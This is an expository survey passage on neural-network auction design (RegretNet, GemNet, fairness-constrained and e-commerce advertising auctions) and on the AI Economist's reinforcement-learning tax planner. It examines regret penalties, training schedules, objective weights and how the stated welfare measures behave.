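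For several bidders, nobody had a formula to compare with, so the researchers compared RegretNet with the best truthful auctions from Likhodedov and Sandholm's restricted families. With two bidders, two goods and uniform values, RegretNet earned 0.878 and the best of those auctions earned 0.862. With ten goods, the researchers compared it with a separate Myerson auction for each good. RegretNet earned 5.541 against 5.310 for three bidders and 6.778 against 6.716 for five.

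The researchers also ran Conitzer and Sandholm's linear program on two bidders and three goods. They rounded each value to one of five levels to keep the table manageable, but the program still had about 100,000 variables and 4 million constraints. It took 69 hours, and a finer grid did not finish within a week. With five levels, the calculated revenue was 1.53, compared with RegretNet's 1.291, but the rounding broke both of Myerson's conditions. Bidders with values between the levels had an average regret of 0.019, and some lost money by taking part. RegretNet took nine hours, kept regret below 0.001 and left no honest bidder worse off.

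### Beating a proven optimum

In Setting I, the learned auction earned 0.554 or 0.557, although no truthful auction can earn more than 0.550 on average. Either the auction was not quite truthful or the test sample happened to include bidders with unusually high valuations.

The optimal auction in Setting I sells either good alone for 2/3 and the pair for about 0.862. A buyer who values one good highly buys the pair if she values the other at more than the difference, about 0.195. Suppose the seller also gives the pair, for 0.862, to any buyer whose report shows that she would prefer the single good by 0.05 or less, provided that she still comes out ahead. This affects about 3% of buyers. Each of them pays 0.195 more than before and could gain up to 0.05 by reporting a lower value for the second good. If everyone reports honestly, revenue rises from 0.549 to 0.555, and average regret is only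 0.00075.

So a breach of truthfulness too small to show in the paper's table is enough to cause the excess. The seller gains eight times as much as the buyers lose, because the rules harm only buyers who were almost indifferent.

There is a limit to what regret can buy. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction learning as a two-player game*, use an older result, attributed to Noam Nisan, for one bidder who adds up the values of her goods. Any auction with revenue P and regret R can be turned into a truthful one that earns at least

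(√P − √R)².

The seller cuts every price by the same percentage ε and lets the buyer choose her own option. A percentage discount takes more off expensive options, so a buyer who would have gained r by switching moves, at worst, to an option whose old price was r/ε lower. Revenue is then at least (1 − ε)(P − R/ε), and choosing ε = √(R/P) gives the formula. No truthful auction earns more than 0.549 in Setting I, so an auction with regret of 0.001 could earn at most 0.597. Revenue of 0.557 needs regret of only about 0.00003.

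Sampling error was also large enough to matter. In the optimal auction, a single buyer's payment has a standard deviation of about 0.39, so the average over the test's 10,000 random buyers has a standard error of about 0.004. The score of 0.554 is little more than one standard error above the optimum, and 0.557 is about two. On these numbers alone, chance could explain the first score and, less plausibly, the second.

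Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess revenue to regret, and later experiments support this explanation. In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) trained RegretNet on Setting I with two limits on regret, set as a share of revenue. It earned 0.551 with a limit of 0.0001 and 0.572 with a limit of 0.001. The standard deviation of revenue in this setting was about 0.006, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.021. In Setting II, where the original RegretNet fell short of the optimum, their version exceeded it, earning 9.951 with regret of 0.0072.

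The revenue figures are also calculated on the assumption that bidders are honest. If a single buyer always makes her most profitable report, she is in effect choosing from a menu, and by the revelation principle the seller then earns no more than the proven optimum. Many buyers may not look for a lie that gains them so little on average, but in the example above only 3% of buyers can gain by lying, and they might find 0.05 on a purchase of 0.862 worth the trouble.

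The same doubt applies to the results for several bidders. Dütting and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that such small regret explained RegretNet's lead over the older truthful auctions, because in Setting I it had added less than 1% to revenue. Experiments by Ivanov and colleagues weaken that argument. With two bidders and two goods, tightening the limit on regret from 0.001 to 0.0001 cut RegretNet's revenue from 0.889 to 0.825, below the 0.862 of the best older truthful auction. With three bidders and ten goods, its revenue fell from 5.59 to 5.02, below the 5.312 from selling each good separately.

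Part of that fall is probably due to the difficulty of training under a tight limit. RegretFormer, Ivanov and colleagues' more expressive network, earned 0.861 with two goods and 5.745 with ten under the same limit. The gain over truthful rules therefore looks real with ten goods but doubtful with two.

Their tests also showed that training can underestimate regret. For RegretNet with three bidders and ten goods, estimated regret was 0.9 times the tight limit with the search used in training, but 3.7 times the limit with a longer search on the finished auction. Training against a short search can remove the lies that this search finds while leaving others. This is a small case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimize for it.

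### A constraint with a price

Truthfulness starts as a requirement that an auction either meets or fails. The score that training minimizes replaces this requirement with a penalty on regret, which is weighed against revenue. With one bidder, a small increase in regret adds λ + ρ × rgt per unit to the score.

In the two-good example, selling the pair to an almost indifferent buyer earns the seller an extra 0.195. If the penalty for regret is 5 per unit, this raises the score whenever the buyer loses less than 0.195/5, or 0.039. With a penalty of 100, the threshold falls to 0.002. At any finite penalty, some buyers are close enough to indifference that overcharging them raises the score. A completely honest rule therefore never scores highest in Setting I, and the best rules only approach complete honesty as the penalty grows without limit.

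The weight on regret, λ, changes throughout training, and so does the ranking of auctions. Rahme and colleagues compare an auction that earns 1.01 with regret of 0.02 and one that earns 1.00 with regret of 0.01. When ρ is 1, the first auction scores higher if λ is 0.1, and the second scores higher if λ is 10. A single training run can include both low and high values of λ.

Engineers choose how the price moves. Rahme and colleagues count five settings: the starting values of λ and ρ, the size of each increase in ρ, and the intervals between updates of each. For one bidder and two goods, the original researchers raised ρ by 50 every 10,000 batches, which would take it from 1 to about 2,000 over 80 passes. For three bidders and ten goods they raised it by 1 at the same interval, and for five bidders and ten goods by 0.25 every 100,000 batches. Rahme and colleagues then tried each schedule on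 all three problems. Each cell gives revenue, with average regret per bidder in brackets:

| Schedule tuned for | One bidder, two goods | Three bidders, ten goods | Five bidders, ten goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bidder, two goods | 0.552 (0.0001) | 4.825 (0.0007) | 4.768 (0.0006) |
| Three bidders, ten goods | 0.573 (0.0012) | 5.527 (0.0017) | 5.424 (0.0033) |
| Five bidders, ten goods | 0.332 (0.0179) | 5.880 (0.0047) | 6.749 (0.0047) |

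In the middle column, each change of schedule raises both revenue and regret. Only the schedule differs across the three rows, which have the same bidders, goods and stated problem.

### Whether the problem itself changes

A good reply to all this is that the problem is still to maximize revenue with zero regret. The multipliers are a way to solve it, much like the step size in any other optimization, and they rise only while regret remains. *ProportionNet* (Kuo, Curry and colleagues, 2020) writes the training as a contest in which the weights minimize C and the multipliers maximize it. If the multipliers can grow without limit, any auction with regret eventually gets an arbitrarily bad score, so the only acceptable solutions are truthful.

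Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, defend using multipliers that adjust during training, rather than fixed penalty weights, in deep learning generally. Suppose the task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. If the penalty on sin x has a fixed weight below 1, the best choice is x = π/2, which exceeds the limit. If the weight is above 1, the best choice is x = 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. No fixed weight leads to the right answer, where sin x equals the limit. Multipliers that respond to the violation do find it, if the updates are suitably damped.

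Ramirez and colleagues also object that fixed penalties weaken accountability. Lowering a penalty relaxes a requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Others can check and dispute a stated limit. They argue that with adjustable multipliers, the speed of adjustment affects only how well the computer solves the problem, not which problem it solves.

By that standard RegretNet does fairly well. Its requirement is explicit, the multipliers respond to violations, and the researchers report regret next to revenue. The worst result in the table, revenue of 0.332 with regret of 0.0179, also supports the reply. Nobody would choose that auction, whatever balance of revenue and honesty they wanted, so it is just a poor solution to the optimization problem.

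The reply is less convincing for the other two results in that column. One auction earns 0.552 with regret of 0.0001, and the other earns 0.573 with regret of 0.0012. A seller could reasonably want either, but neither solves the stated problem exactly, because that requires zero regret. Since no finite penalty on regret is enough in Setting I, every training run has to stop short of the solution. The schedule and the stopping time then determine how much bidders can still gain by lying, and the engineers who choose them may be thinking only about convergence.

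A rising penalty on regret brings the score closer to the stated requirement over a normal run, so it is not drift in itself. The gap could widen if someone tried several schedules and kept the one with the highest revenue. For one bidder and two goods, that would be the schedule with twelve times the regret. Rahme and colleagues' conversion formula offers some protection, because it compares auctions by the revenue they would still guarantee after being made truthful. That revenue is 0.537 for the auction with less regret and 0.522 for the other, which reverses their ranking. When they wrote, it was a major open problem whether the formula also holds for strategy-proof auctions with several bidders. They replaced RegretNet's score with one based on √P − √R, which has no schedule to tune, and got results as good or better.

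Ivanov and colleagues let the designer set the acceptable regret as a percentage of revenue, which they call a regret budget. A single multiplier rises when estimated regret is over the budget and falls when it is under. The budget starts loose and tightens during training, because a strict limit too early can lead to low-regret rules that earn little revenue. The October 2026 paper on correlated bidders uses a similar rule, raising the penalty when regret exceeds 0.0001 and lowering it otherwise.

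A seller can understand and argue about a budget of 0.1% of revenue, which she cannot do with ρ. But the budget openly changes the problem from achieving no regret to allowing an approved amount, and the method is designed to use the full amount. Ivanov and colleagues advise that a classic truthful auction may earn more where any breach of truthfulness is highly undesirable.

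## Exact guarantees, added goals and commercial use of learned auctions

RegretNet can represent auction rules that reward bidders for lying, and it relies on a training penalty to discourage them. Other learned auctions use networks that can represent only truthful rules. Researchers had such networks for a single buyer by 2019 and for several bidders by 2022, though with several bidders the guarantee reduces revenue, limits generality or adds computing time. Around the same time, researchers added fairness to the objective, and Chinese e-commerce platforms began to sell advertising space through learned auctions.

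### A menu for one buyer

Dütting and colleagues published RochetNet, a menu for a single buyer, alongside RegretNet. Each line of the menu lists a price and the probability of getting each good, and one line always offers no goods at a price of zero. The buyer reports her values, and the auction gives her the line that is best for her under those reported values.

For example, the optimal rules for RegretNet's first test case are a menu of this kind, with either good alone priced at 2/3 and the pair at about 0.862. A buyer who values the goods at 0.9 and 0.3 would gain 0.233 from the first good alone and 0.338 from the pair, so she gets the pair. A false report cannot change any price, so at best it leaves her as well off as a truthful one.

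Training adjusts the probabilities and prices to raise revenue, with no penalty for regret. With enough lines, RochetNet can approximate any truthful rules for one buyer. Researchers used existing proof methods for the single-buyer case to confirm that some of the learned menus were previously unknown optimal auctions.

### Affine maximizers for several bidders

*Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) gets exact truthfulness with several bidders by using affine maximizers, the weighted versions of VCG that Likhodedov and Sandholm had searched in 2004. The new method learns the list of possible allocations as well as the weights and bonuses, and the list can include lotteries. As before, the auction picks the allocation with the highest total of weighted values plus bonus.

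Bidder i pays the amount by which her presence lowers the rest of this total, divided by her weight wᵢ. Her gain, which is her value minus her payment, is therefore

(1/wᵢ) × [adjusted total with her − best adjusted total without her].

Her bid cannot affect the second term. If she tells the truth, the auction picks the allocation that maximizes the first term. She therefore cannot gain by lying, whatever weights, bonuses and allocations the training produces.

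The drawback is that the best truthful rules may not be affine maximizers. With two bidders and two goods with uniformly distributed values, the learned affine maximizer earned 0.868, against RegretNet's 0.878. With three bidders and ten goods, it earned 5.345, well below RegretNet's 5.541 and only slightly above the 5.31 from selling each good separately. With five bidders and ten goods, several attempts failed to beat separate sales. Curry and colleagues think regret probably accounts for less than half of RegretNet's lead with ten goods.

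In return, the seller gets rules she can read. Training for two bidders and two goods began with 4,096 allocations, but the finished auctions used only seven to ten. The seller can print that list with its bonuses and show it to bidders, whereas a RegretNet auction is fully described only by the network's weights.

### GemNet

In any strategy-proof auction, each bidder in effect chooses from a menu that can depend on the other bids but not on her own. The difficulty for a designer is that two bidders may choose the same item. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) gives an example with two bidders, Squirrel and Panda. Squirrel's best option is the first item and Panda's is both items, so the auction would have to sell the first item twice.

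Reducing both bidders' shares would break the guarantee. Panda's share would then depend on what Squirrel chose from a menu that Panda's bid had helped to set, so Panda could gain by bidding to change Squirrel's choice.

To prevent these clashes, GemNet penalizes menus during training if they lead bidders to choose the same item. After training, an optimization program works through a grid of possible bids and changes prices until no clash remains. In the example, it can raise the price of the pair until Panda prefers the second item alone. A safety margin covers bids that fall between the grid points. The repair is always possible because a bidder will choose nothing if prices are high enough.

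So GemNet still needs a penalty with an adjustable weight, but the penalty is on overselling instead of regret. A badly chosen weight leaves more clashes to repair and can reduce the seller's revenue, but unlike RegretNet's penalty schedule, it cannot give bidders a reason to lie.

This guarantee takes a lot of computation. For two bidders and two goods, the simplest version of the repair would solve 10,000 programs averaging 9,771 seconds each, which would take one machine about three years. Shortcuts that use the nearly compatible menus from training cut this to about an hour. The grid still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and goods, and the tests went up to eight bidders and ten goods.

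GemNet earned more than the best earlier learned affine maximizer in every setting tested, by 1.8% with two bidders and two goods and by 2.6% with three of each. In the smaller case it earned 0.878, according to the paper's table (0.898 in the text). The table's figure matches RegretNet's original score, so exactly truthful auctions can earn as much as RegretNet. However, Curry and colleagues list an older truthful auction that earns 0.871, so the gain over such auctions is small.

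### Guarantees in 2026

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* compares only auctions that are exactly truthful. Its own learned auctions came on average within 0.26% of an upper bound on revenue, and a version of RegretNet made fully strategy-proof came within 2.7%. Some hand-made auctions also earned more than this version of RegretNet.

Jiang and colleagues also guaranteed their upper bounds on revenue by construction. Every bound their network produces is valid, though poor training makes it less informative.

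Designers still accept approximate truthfulness where exact truthfulness is hard to achieve. Two papers from October 2026 study auctions in which advertisers bid for prominence in AI-generated images. *DiffAuction* (2026) uses a learned affine maximizer and is exactly truthful. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) uses approximate payments, and in its tests an advertiser could gain up to 4% by misreporting. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) alters a trained network's internal features to see how payments and the incentive to misreport change. An owner can do this without retraining the auction, but it does not make the auction truthful.

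### Fairness as a formula

ProportionNet, which Kuo and colleagues built on RegretNet's penalty method, adds fairness to the written objective. It is meant for advertisements for jobs, credit and housing, where companies have a legal duty not to discriminate. A 2015 study found that men saw advertisements for better-paid jobs than women did. This can happen even when an employer wants to reach everyone, because if women cost more to reach, a low bid reaches mostly men. In the auction model, the people who see the advertisements are the goods for sale. They do not bid, and no participation constraint protects them.

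The fairness condition compares two users, j and j′:

Σᵢ |zᵢⱼ − zᵢⱼ′| ≤ d(j, j′).

Here zᵢⱼ is the probability that user j sees advertiser i's advertisement. The sum runs over one category of advertisers, such as employers, and d is the distance between the two users. Suppose two users are equally qualified and the designer sets their distance at 0.1. If two employers reach one user with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 and the other with 0.5 and 0.3, the differences add up to 0.3, three times the limit. Training penalizes the excess in the same way as regret.

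ProportionNet therefore maximizes revenue subject to truthfulness and fairness. The researchers took the formula from earlier work on advertising auctions, but users must supply the distances and categories. Choosing those inputs involves most of the moral judgement, such as deciding whether two applicants with the same degree but different experience count as similar.

### Fairness learned from people's judgements

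Peri, Curry and colleagues call such definitions "defensible but somewhat arbitrary" in *PreferenceNet* (2021). Definitions can also conflict. If an auction shows two users advertiser A 90% of the time and advertiser B 10% of the time, it treats the users identically and satisfies ProportionNet's condition, but it fails a quota that gives every advertiser at least 20% of each user's views. Peri and colleagues tested both definitions.

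Their alternative is to learn fairness from examples. They asked 345 people to compare pairs of auction outcomes without defining fairness for them. The method compares each outcome with several others and labels it good or bad based on how often it is preferred. A small neural network learns to predict these labels and gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1. They then train the auction on revenue, regret and this score, so it is optimized partly for predicted approval.

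During training, the auction starts to produce outcomes unlike those in the original examples. Every five passes through the data, the method therefore adds 5,000 of the auction's own outcomes to the scoring network's training set. The scoring network labels these outcomes itself, which avoids the cost of collecting more human judgements. Peri and colleagues found that this worked well in practice. But if the network misjudges a new kind of outcome, retraining on its own labels may reinforce the mistake, because there are no human judgements of that outcome to correct it.

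The researchers also decided how much the survey respondents' judgements about fair outcomes should count. They kept the version of the auction with the best combined score, giving a weight of 0.45 to agreement with the fairness labels, 0.45 to low regret and 0.1 to revenue.

### Learned auctions on shopping platforms

Online platforms have long sold advertising slots through the generalized second-price auction (GSP). It ranks advertisements by bid times predicted click rate and charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept the slot. *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes Deep GSP, a replacement from the Chinese company Alibaba. In this auction, a neural network computes the ranking score from the bid and information about the user, product and advertiser.

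The written objective is a weighted sum,

w₁ × revenue + w₂ × click rate + w₃ × purchase rate + w₄ × value of sales,

with other measures possible. Suppose, on some common scale, one advertisement would bring revenue of 10 and sales of 2, and another revenue of 8 and sales of 5. With weights of 0.8 on revenue and 0.2 on sales, the first scores 8.4 and the second 7.4. With equal weights, the second wins by 6.5 to 6.

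The platform sets the weights. Zhang and colleagues treat them as inputs and note that a platform may favour clicks and revenue on ordinary days, and purchases and sales during shopping festivals. *Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes Deep GSP's successor on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, where the platform can also adjust the weights to suit its business strategy. In one live test, the engineers tuned the weights until revenue matched that of an older auction, then measured the gains in clicks and sales. Because those weights were chosen to reach a revenue level, they do not show how much the platform values shoppers or advertisers.

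Deep GSP gives advertisers some protection when the weights change. Under the new rules, each advertiser's gain must be at least 1 − ε times her average gain under a benchmark auction. The platform chooses ε and the benchmark, which can be the auction currently in use. If ε is 10% and the platform resets the benchmark to the current auction after every change, five changes could leave an advertiser with 0.9⁵, or 59%, of her original gain, even if each change met this requirement.

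### What truthfulness means on Taobao

Neural Auction is truthful for advertisers who want the best slot they can get without paying more than a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues argue that this describes many advertisers on Taobao, who use automatic bidding. Such an advertiser gains nothing by bidding below her limit, because she may lose a better slot and will not pay less for the one she keeps. When revenue was the only objective, misreporting could reduce such an advertiser's payment by only 0.042%.

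The same auction does much worse by the usual standard, where an advertiser cares about her value minus her payment. In *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated that such an advertiser could raise her gain under Neural Auction by 8.4% or 10.1% by misreporting, depending on the assumed distribution of values. Their own auction, also from Alibaba, reduced this to 2.1% or 3.7%.

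The auction accounts for how neighbouring advertisements affect each other's clicks. There are 254 million ways to choose and order five advertisements from 50 candidates, too many to check for each page view, so a network builds the list one advertisement at a time. The auction's written objective is the platform's revenue alone, with truthfulness and participation as constraints. The choice of objective made a difference in an offline test, where VCG, which maximizes the total value to advertisers, drew 2.1% more clicks but earned 14.1% less than the learned auction.

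### Live tests

| Test on Taobao | Compared with | Platform revenue | Click rate | Purchase rate | Value of sales | Advertisers' return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Auction, two weeks in 2021 | An adjusted GSP | Held level | +11.6% | +31.3% | +16.2% | Not reported |
| Neural Auction, nearly two months | GSP | +5.7% | +18.9% | +14.7% | +14.5% | Not reported |
| Contextual Generative Auction, one week in 2023 | Neural Auction | +3.2% | +1.4% | Not reported | +6.4% | +3.5% |

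(The gains in the first row come from separate settings of the weights, each aimed at a single measure besides revenue.)

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the extra revenue came from better placement rather than higher charges for the same results. The figures support this for advertisers as a group, since sales rose faster than revenue, but they do not show how many individual advertisers lost out. A one-week test on 2% of traffic also gives advertisers little time or reason to change their bids, so it is weak evidence of what would happen once they learned to exploit the remaining gains from misreporting.

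The platform is the principal in all these auctions. Advertisers and shoppers affect the objective only through the measures the platform includes, the weights it gives those measures, or the constraints it accepts. Clicks and purchases are proxies for the shopper's experience, although a shopper can click on an advertisement and regret it. The weights do not settle whether the people subject to the rules have a claim of their own on the objective.

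More recent systems leave more decisions to the learned model. *EGA-V2* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Meituan that chooses the advertisements, their images, their positions and the payments together. The objective is again expected platform revenue, and the results come from offline tests. To protect the user's experience, the model cannot reorder the unsponsored results, but another system has already ranked those by expected sales.

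*MetaStrategy* (2026) reports a July 2026 live test of a ranking system, not an auction, that uses a language model to write its strategies. Transaction value per user rose by 2.83%, while changes in the number of transactions (−0.24%) and in advertisers' spending (+0.87%) were not statistically significant. The paper treats advertisers' spending, which is a cost to them, as a positive measure of the platform's commercial value.

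## The AI Economist and taxes set by reinforcement learning, 2020 to 2022

Learned auctions such as RegretNet and GemNet make honest bidding the best or nearly the best choice, so the designer can assume that bidders will be honest. A government that sets income tax rates cannot predict behaviour so easily. People may respond to a new rate by working less, changing occupations or moving income from one year to another, and the best rate depends on how they respond. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated economy in which a computer learns both the taxes and the responses. A follow-up paper (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) added longer training, more test cases and a stronger comparison. Most of the team worked at the software company Salesforce.

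### Workers and a planner that learn together

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making actions more likely if they led to high scores, called rewards. Here the program is a neural network that takes in what a worker or a government can observe and gives a probability for each possible action.

Each simulated worker i learns to maximize

E[ uᵢ,₀ + Σₜ γᵗ (uᵢ,ₜ − uᵢ,ₜ₋₁) ], where uᵢ,ₜ = (Cᵢ,ₜ^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − Lᵢ,ₜ.

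Here u is her utility, C is the number of coins she holds after tax, and L is all the labour she has done so far. A positive η makes each extra coin worth less than the last. If η is 1/2, going from 100 coins to 200 adds 8.3 to her utility, while going from 400 to 500 adds only 4.7. Her reward at each step is the change in her utility, and the discount factor γ, which is 0.998, makes later changes count for less.

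The government is a planner that learns to maximize the same kind of sum, with social welfare in place of one worker's utility:

E[ swf₀ + Σₜ γᵗ (swfₜ − swfₜ₋₁) ].

The planner can see the workers' coins, materials and trades but not their skills. At the start of each tax year, it sets a marginal rate, meaning the tax on an extra coin of income, for each of seven income brackets. The researchers copied the brackets from the 2018 US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. Each rate is a multiple of 5%, so the planner chooses from about 1.8 billion possible schedules. All workers face the same schedule and receive an equal share of the revenue.

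Training the workers and the planner at once is unstable, because the best amount of work and the best tax rates depend on each other. Untrained workers make this worse because they spend labour on useless actions and earn little. If the planner is also trying high rates at random, the workers may find that doing nothing scores best and stop experimenting. The planner then learns about taxes from workers who no longer respond to them.

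Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by introducing the difficulties gradually:

1. Workers train for 50 million steps without taxes, while the cost of labour rises from a low level to its full value.
2. Taxes begin under a cap, which rises during training. In the 2020 version it went from 10% to 100%.
3. The planner's score at first includes a large bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. For one bracket, entropy is 0 if the planner always makes the same choice and about 3.1 if it picks equally often among its 22 options (21 rates, or no change).
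4. The researchers then reduce the bonus, and the planner starts to optimize the rates. Training with taxes lasts a billion steps in all.

The forced randomness exposes workers to many tax schedules, so they learn how to respond to each before the planner settles on one. When the researchers reduced the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve.

The bonus rewards random taxes, which no government wants for their own sake, so the training score temporarily differs from the stated objective. The discount factor, γ, has a more lasting effect because it gives later welfare less weight. In a simulated run of 1,000 steps, a rise in welfare on the last step counts only 14% as much as an equal rise on the first. Zheng and colleagues kept γ below 1 because this helps training, and did not otherwise tune it. A government that cared equally about all ten simulated years would have a different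 objective.

Unlike the linear programs of 2002, this method offers no proof that it has found the best rules. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and can arrive at a poor solution without any sign of it. Zheng and colleagues found that repeated runs in the same setting produced similar tax schedules, with a median distance of 0.15 between them, compared with 0.57 between schedules from different settings. The schedules are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a single run, but all the runs could share a flaw.

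### Gather-Trade-Build

The main simulation has four workers on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, or ten workers on a grid of 40 by 40. Wood and stone appear on certain squares, and workers walk there to collect them. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns her between 10 and 30 coins depending on her building skill. She can also buy and sell materials on a market at prices of up to 10 coins. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour. Each run covers ten tax years of 100 steps.

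The workers learn to specialize, though nobody assigns them jobs. In the 2020 version, the least skilled worker earned 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earned 22.2. The two least skilled learned to gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. This economy produces the most income and the least equality when there are no taxes.

The researchers adjusted skills and labour costs until the spread of incomes roughly matched that of the United States in 2018. The economy is still very simple, and nobody in it can study, retire or move abroad.

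### Saez's formula

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner mainly with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at income z as

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) e(z)).

The formula balances a gain against a loss. Suppose the government slightly raises the tax rate on a narrow band of income around z. Everyone who earns more than that pays a little more tax. G(z) is the value the government places on a coin those people hold, where a coin shared equally among everyone is worth 1. Each coin it takes from them and shares equally therefore adds 1 − G(z) to welfare.

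The loss comes from people whose income falls within the band. They keep less of each extra coin, so they work less, and the government loses tax on what they no longer earn. The elasticity e(z) measures this response as the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep of each extra coin rises by 1%. The remaining term, a(z) = z f(z)/(1 − F(z)), compares the income at stake in the band with the number of people above it, where F(z) is the share of people who earn at most z and f is its density. The rate is best when a further increase would lose as much as it gained.

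If G is 0.4 and a is 1, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 41%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 17%.

The first test used an economy that fits Saez's assumptions. A hundred workers each decide once how many hours to work, and no one's decision affects anyone else's earnings. The planner arrived at almost the same rates and the same welfare as Saez's formula, so the training can find a known optimum in a simple case. Nobody has a formula for the optimum in Gather-Trade-Build, so researchers can only compare the planner's schedules with other schedules.

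### Gains in the larger economy

In a version of Gather-Trade-Build with four connected regions, the planner improved on Saez's formula by these amounts:

| Welfare measure | Four workers | Ten workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Utilitarian" (utility weighted by inverse income) | 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The planner also had the highest average score on both measures in four other ten-worker worlds, where water separated workers from some of the materials. In one of them, its lead over the US federal schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

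The comparison slightly favours the planner on equality times productivity, because the researchers trained it directly on that product. Saez's formula maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, and the researchers could only tune its elasticity to suit the product. This may partly explain why the gains are larger on that measure.

The 2020 version by Zheng and colleagues reported a gain of 16%, but its formula used an elasticity estimated from the workers' behaviour. In 2022 the researchers tried many elasticities and kept the one that gave the formula its best score. Other changes between the versions may also have contributed to the smaller gain in 2022.

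Economists usually estimate elasticity by measuring how incomes change under different tax rates. In the four-worker economy, this method gave 0.87, which means raising a flat tax from 20% to 30% would reduce income by about 11%. But the formula produced the most welfare when the researchers assumed an elasticity of about 3, at which the same tax increase would reduce income by 33%.

Trade explains a large part of this. Only the most skilled builder earns enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rises, she buys less wood and stone, their prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not change another person's income. An exaggerated elasticity lowers the rates, which partly makes up for leaving out this effect.

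The workers also learned to reduce their tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 60% on the first 160 coins and 20% above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 192 in tax, but if she earns all 320 in one year, she pays 128. High earners did this under the planner's schedules, which taxed some high incomes at lower rates than middle incomes, but not under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. The planner lost revenue this way but still collected more than the other systems.

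Workers learned to shift income during training, so the planner's score already accounted for this. The score would not account for a method of avoiding tax that real people discovered later, and the schedule could then produce less welfare than the score indicated.

Later work has reported much larger gains. Rawat describes a 2025 system by Mi and colleagues with 1,000 simulated taxpayers, in which output per person under a learned policy was about four times as high as under Saez's formula and 19 times as high as under the US federal schedule. Better tax rates alone seem very unlikely to produce such gains in a real country, so the result probably reflects the design of the simulation more than the effects of taxes.

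### A test with people

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played a version of the game in five-minute rounds under four systems: no tax, the US federal schedule, Saez's rates and the learned rates. Each participant received $5 and a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game.

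The game had no trading because the researchers could not find a trading interface that was easy enough for people to use. People also produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the tax bracket thresholds by three.

The learned rates followed a fixed schedule, without a planner to adjust them each year. The researchers called the schedule "Camelback" for its shape and selected it from several that had done at least as well as the older systems in simulation. In a first batch with 58 participants, it did about as well as Saez's rates on equality times productivity, and its only statistically significant advantage was over having no tax. In a second batch with 51 participants, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on welfare weighted by inverse income.

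This is mild evidence that a schedule learned from simulated workers can work for people. Its clear advantage was on a measure that the planner had not trained on. Participants also behaved in ways the simulated workers had not, such as blocking others from materials or trapping them in corners. Because the bonus formula assigned participants their goals, the test could not show whether they thought the taxes were fair.

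### What the two measures reward

People wrote both of the planner's objectives, and neither is quite what its name suggests. A utilitarian measure usually adds up everyone's utility with equal weights. The 2020 version uses the word in this way and lists inverse-income weighting as a separate option. The 2022 version by Zheng and colleagues calls any weighted sum of utilities utilitarian, and uses

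swf = Σᵢ ωᵢ uᵢ,

where each weight ωᵢ is proportional to 1/Cᵢ and the weights add up to 1. A worker with 100 coins therefore counts nine times as much as a worker with 900.

In the one-step economy, these weights are the only reason to redistribute income. Utility there rises linearly with income, so an extra coin is worth the same to a rich worker as to a poor one. With equal weights, the best policy would be no tax.

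Because the weights change with income, the measure can also fall when someone gains and nobody loses. Suppose, leaving labour aside, that two workers have 100 and 900 coins and η is 1/2. Their utilities are 18 and 58 and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so welfare is 22. If the richer worker then has 1,600 coins, her utility rises to 78 but her weight drops to about 0.06, and welfare falls to 21.5. A government could want to help the poor most without thinking this change made society worse off.

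The other measure is

swf = [1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini] × Σᵢ Cᵢ,

where N is the number of workers and the Gini index measures inequality. The part in square brackets is equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same and 0 if one worker has everything. The sum is productivity. The following example shows what happens when a flat tax of 50% replaces no tax and the simulation shares the revenue equally:

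| | Coins held by each worker | Total | Equality | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | 10, 30, 60, 300 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 50% tax, everyone earns as before | 55, 65, 80, 200 | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |
| 50% tax, everyone earns 60% less | 22, 26, 32, 80 | 160 | 0.625 | 100 |

The first and last rows have the same score, although in the last row everyone except the poorest worker has less money. With four workers, the product works out to

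2 × (poorest) + 4/3 × (second poorest) + 2/3 × (second richest) + 0 × (richest).

"Equality times productivity" places no value on the richest worker's money, because an extra coin for her raises productivity but lowers equality by just enough to cancel the gain. Few people would guess this from the name, which sounds like an even compromise. The richest worker's income matters to the planner only because the planner can tax it and because she buys materials from the others. The measure also ignores how hard anyone works.

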